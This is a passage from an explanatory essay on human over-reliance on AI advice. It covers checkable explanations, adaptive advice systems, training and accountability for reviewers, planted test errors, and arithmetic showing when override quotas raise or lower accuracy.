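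The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI system together to do better than either would alone. The successes mostly involve explanations that people can check. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) cites *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), in which people made better decisions when they saw similar examples than when they saw which features had influenced the AI. Lumbroso also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people were better at telling the two apart when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

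*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations help only when checking an answer takes less work than finding it. For example, a bail commissioner can't check a prediction that someone will miss court. But if the AI's explanation lists the dates of two missed hearings, she can check whether they belong to another person.

### Advice that adapts to the user

A system could also decide, case by case, how much help to give. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes one that chose between giving no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or advice only on request. It learned from the results of 142 earlier participants which kind of help worked best for different people and questions. Harvard's engineering school announced the study's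 journal publication in 2026 and presented the method as a possible answer to over-reliance.

In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants chose the better of two exercise programmes for fictitious patients. They did better with an AI adviser trained for accuracy than with one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking got 75 per cent right with the adviser trained for accuracy, while the AI alone got 71 per cent. In the second, people who enjoy such thinking less got 77 per cent right with it, while the AI alone got 73 per cent.

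These gains came largely from withholding advice when the AI was wrong, and the researchers had told the system which answers were wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. There were only two programmes to choose from, so a system with that information could always be right by recommending the other one when its answer was wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own confidence, which is sometimes high when it is wrong. The experiments therefore show what adaptation could achieve under ideal conditions.

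The researchers also trained a version to help people learn, then tested what people had learned without any AI. In the first experiment, people less inclined to effortful thinking learned more with this version than with the one trained for accuracy. The second experiment did not reproduce this result. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a later manuscript on the same study, the researchers write that they know of only one technique shown in a study to help people learn, which is to give an explanation without a recommendation.

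That technique shows that the goals can conflict. In the second experiment, people less inclined to effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they followed the AI's mistakes more often. In the first experiment, how often people followed wrong advice had practically no correlation with how much they learned. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who catch more of a system's errors are also getting better at working without it.

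### Training, accountability and time to check

Training is meant to prepare people in advance to recognise bad advice. The trial of doctors with AI training in Pakistan can't show whether this works, because it had no untrained group. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on clinical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. In the *AI Watchdog* trial, people briefed on manipulative tactics reported manipulative messages somewhat more often than people who had no briefing, but the two groups accepted steered advice about as often. The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

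Holding people accountable for outcomes gives them a reason to check advice. The nearest evidence comes from studies that paid people for accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's study, pay and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which people solving puzzles rejected wrong advice, but bonuses made no significant difference to the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues. At work, people have to be held accountable for following bad advice as well as for overriding good advice, or they will defer more. They would also need to learn how their cases turned out.

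Lumbroso proposes recording each important choice together with what would have changed it. A caseworker might write that she accepted a high score because the father had moved back in, and would otherwise have closed the case. A colleague could check whether he had moved back, and whether she closes similar cases when the father is absent. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with software projects, not a controlled trial. Keeping these records would take staff time, and people could invent plausible reasons afterwards.

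Planting errors in live work can train reviewers as well as test them. Airport security staff sometimes see images of fake weapons projected onto X-rays of real bags. A reviewer who handles 50 files a day with a tool that errs once in 200 cases meets a real mistake about every four days, and may never learn that she missed it. One planted mistake a day would give her five times as many chances to catch an error, and she would find out the same afternoon whether she caught the planted one. But someone has to withdraw every planted file before it affects anyone, and reviewers may learn to spot the planted mistakes without getting better at finding real ones.

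Lighter caseloads would help if people accept bad advice because they lack time to examine it. Experiments on time pressure give only indirect and mixed evidence. Pathologists in a study by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on AI under a time limit, while participants in Shaw and Nave's study followed wrong advice about as often with a limit as without one. A more direct test would give randomly chosen staff fewer files and count how many planted mistakes they caught. Extra staff time is expensive, and it can't help reviewers who have nothing to check the advice against, like the Dutch officials who saw a family's risk score but not the reasons for it.

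### When more overrides make results worse

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 950 are right. A reviewer who approves everything makes 50 mistakes. Her manager, worried about rubber-stamping, tells her to override 100. She is good at spotting errors and finds 30 of the 50, but to reach 100 she also has to reject 70 correct recommendations. She now accepts 20 wrong recommendations instead of 50, but her total mistakes have risen from 50 to 90.

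In general, if the tool is right with probability p, overriding improves accuracy only when

(chance of overriding a wrong recommendation) ÷ (chance of overriding a right one) > p ÷ (1 − p).

When a tool is right 75 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. That ratio has to be more than 19 for a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, and more than 99 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. The reviewer in the example overrides 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and about 7 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of about eight.

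In the meal experiment, forcing people to think raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and appeared to lower it by 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same however good the AI was, forcing people to think would improve overall accuracy only with a system that was right less than about 79 per cent of the time. With one that was right 95 per cent of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points.

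Some mistakes are worse than others, so accuracy isn't always the right measure. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, the manager's quota prevents 30 wrong acceptances and causes 70 wrong overrides. The quota is worth having if a wrong acceptance does more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much harm as a wrong override. That might well be true if the tool recommends closing reports of child abuse and an override only means a home visit.

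A designer who cares only about accuracy may do best by giving people less freedom. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) describes earlier systems that control how much choice experts have and help them outperform both the software and their own unaided judgement. The experts don't have to work out when to trust the software, but they can't choose any option it has already removed.

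Keeping people able to work without the system can also mean more mistakes, but it can be worthwhile even when the system is better than they are. Suppose staff get 95 per cent of cases right with a tool and 80 per cent without it. If they decided a random tenth of cases alone, an arrangement much like the cap in Oberman's model of reliance, they would make 1.5 more mistakes per 100 cases. But they would keep practising, and the organisation could measure how much the tool changes their decisions. Where an extra mistake could kill someone, a hospital might use past cases for this practice instead. How much practice people need depends on how quickly their skills fade, which an experiment lasting less than an hour can't measure.
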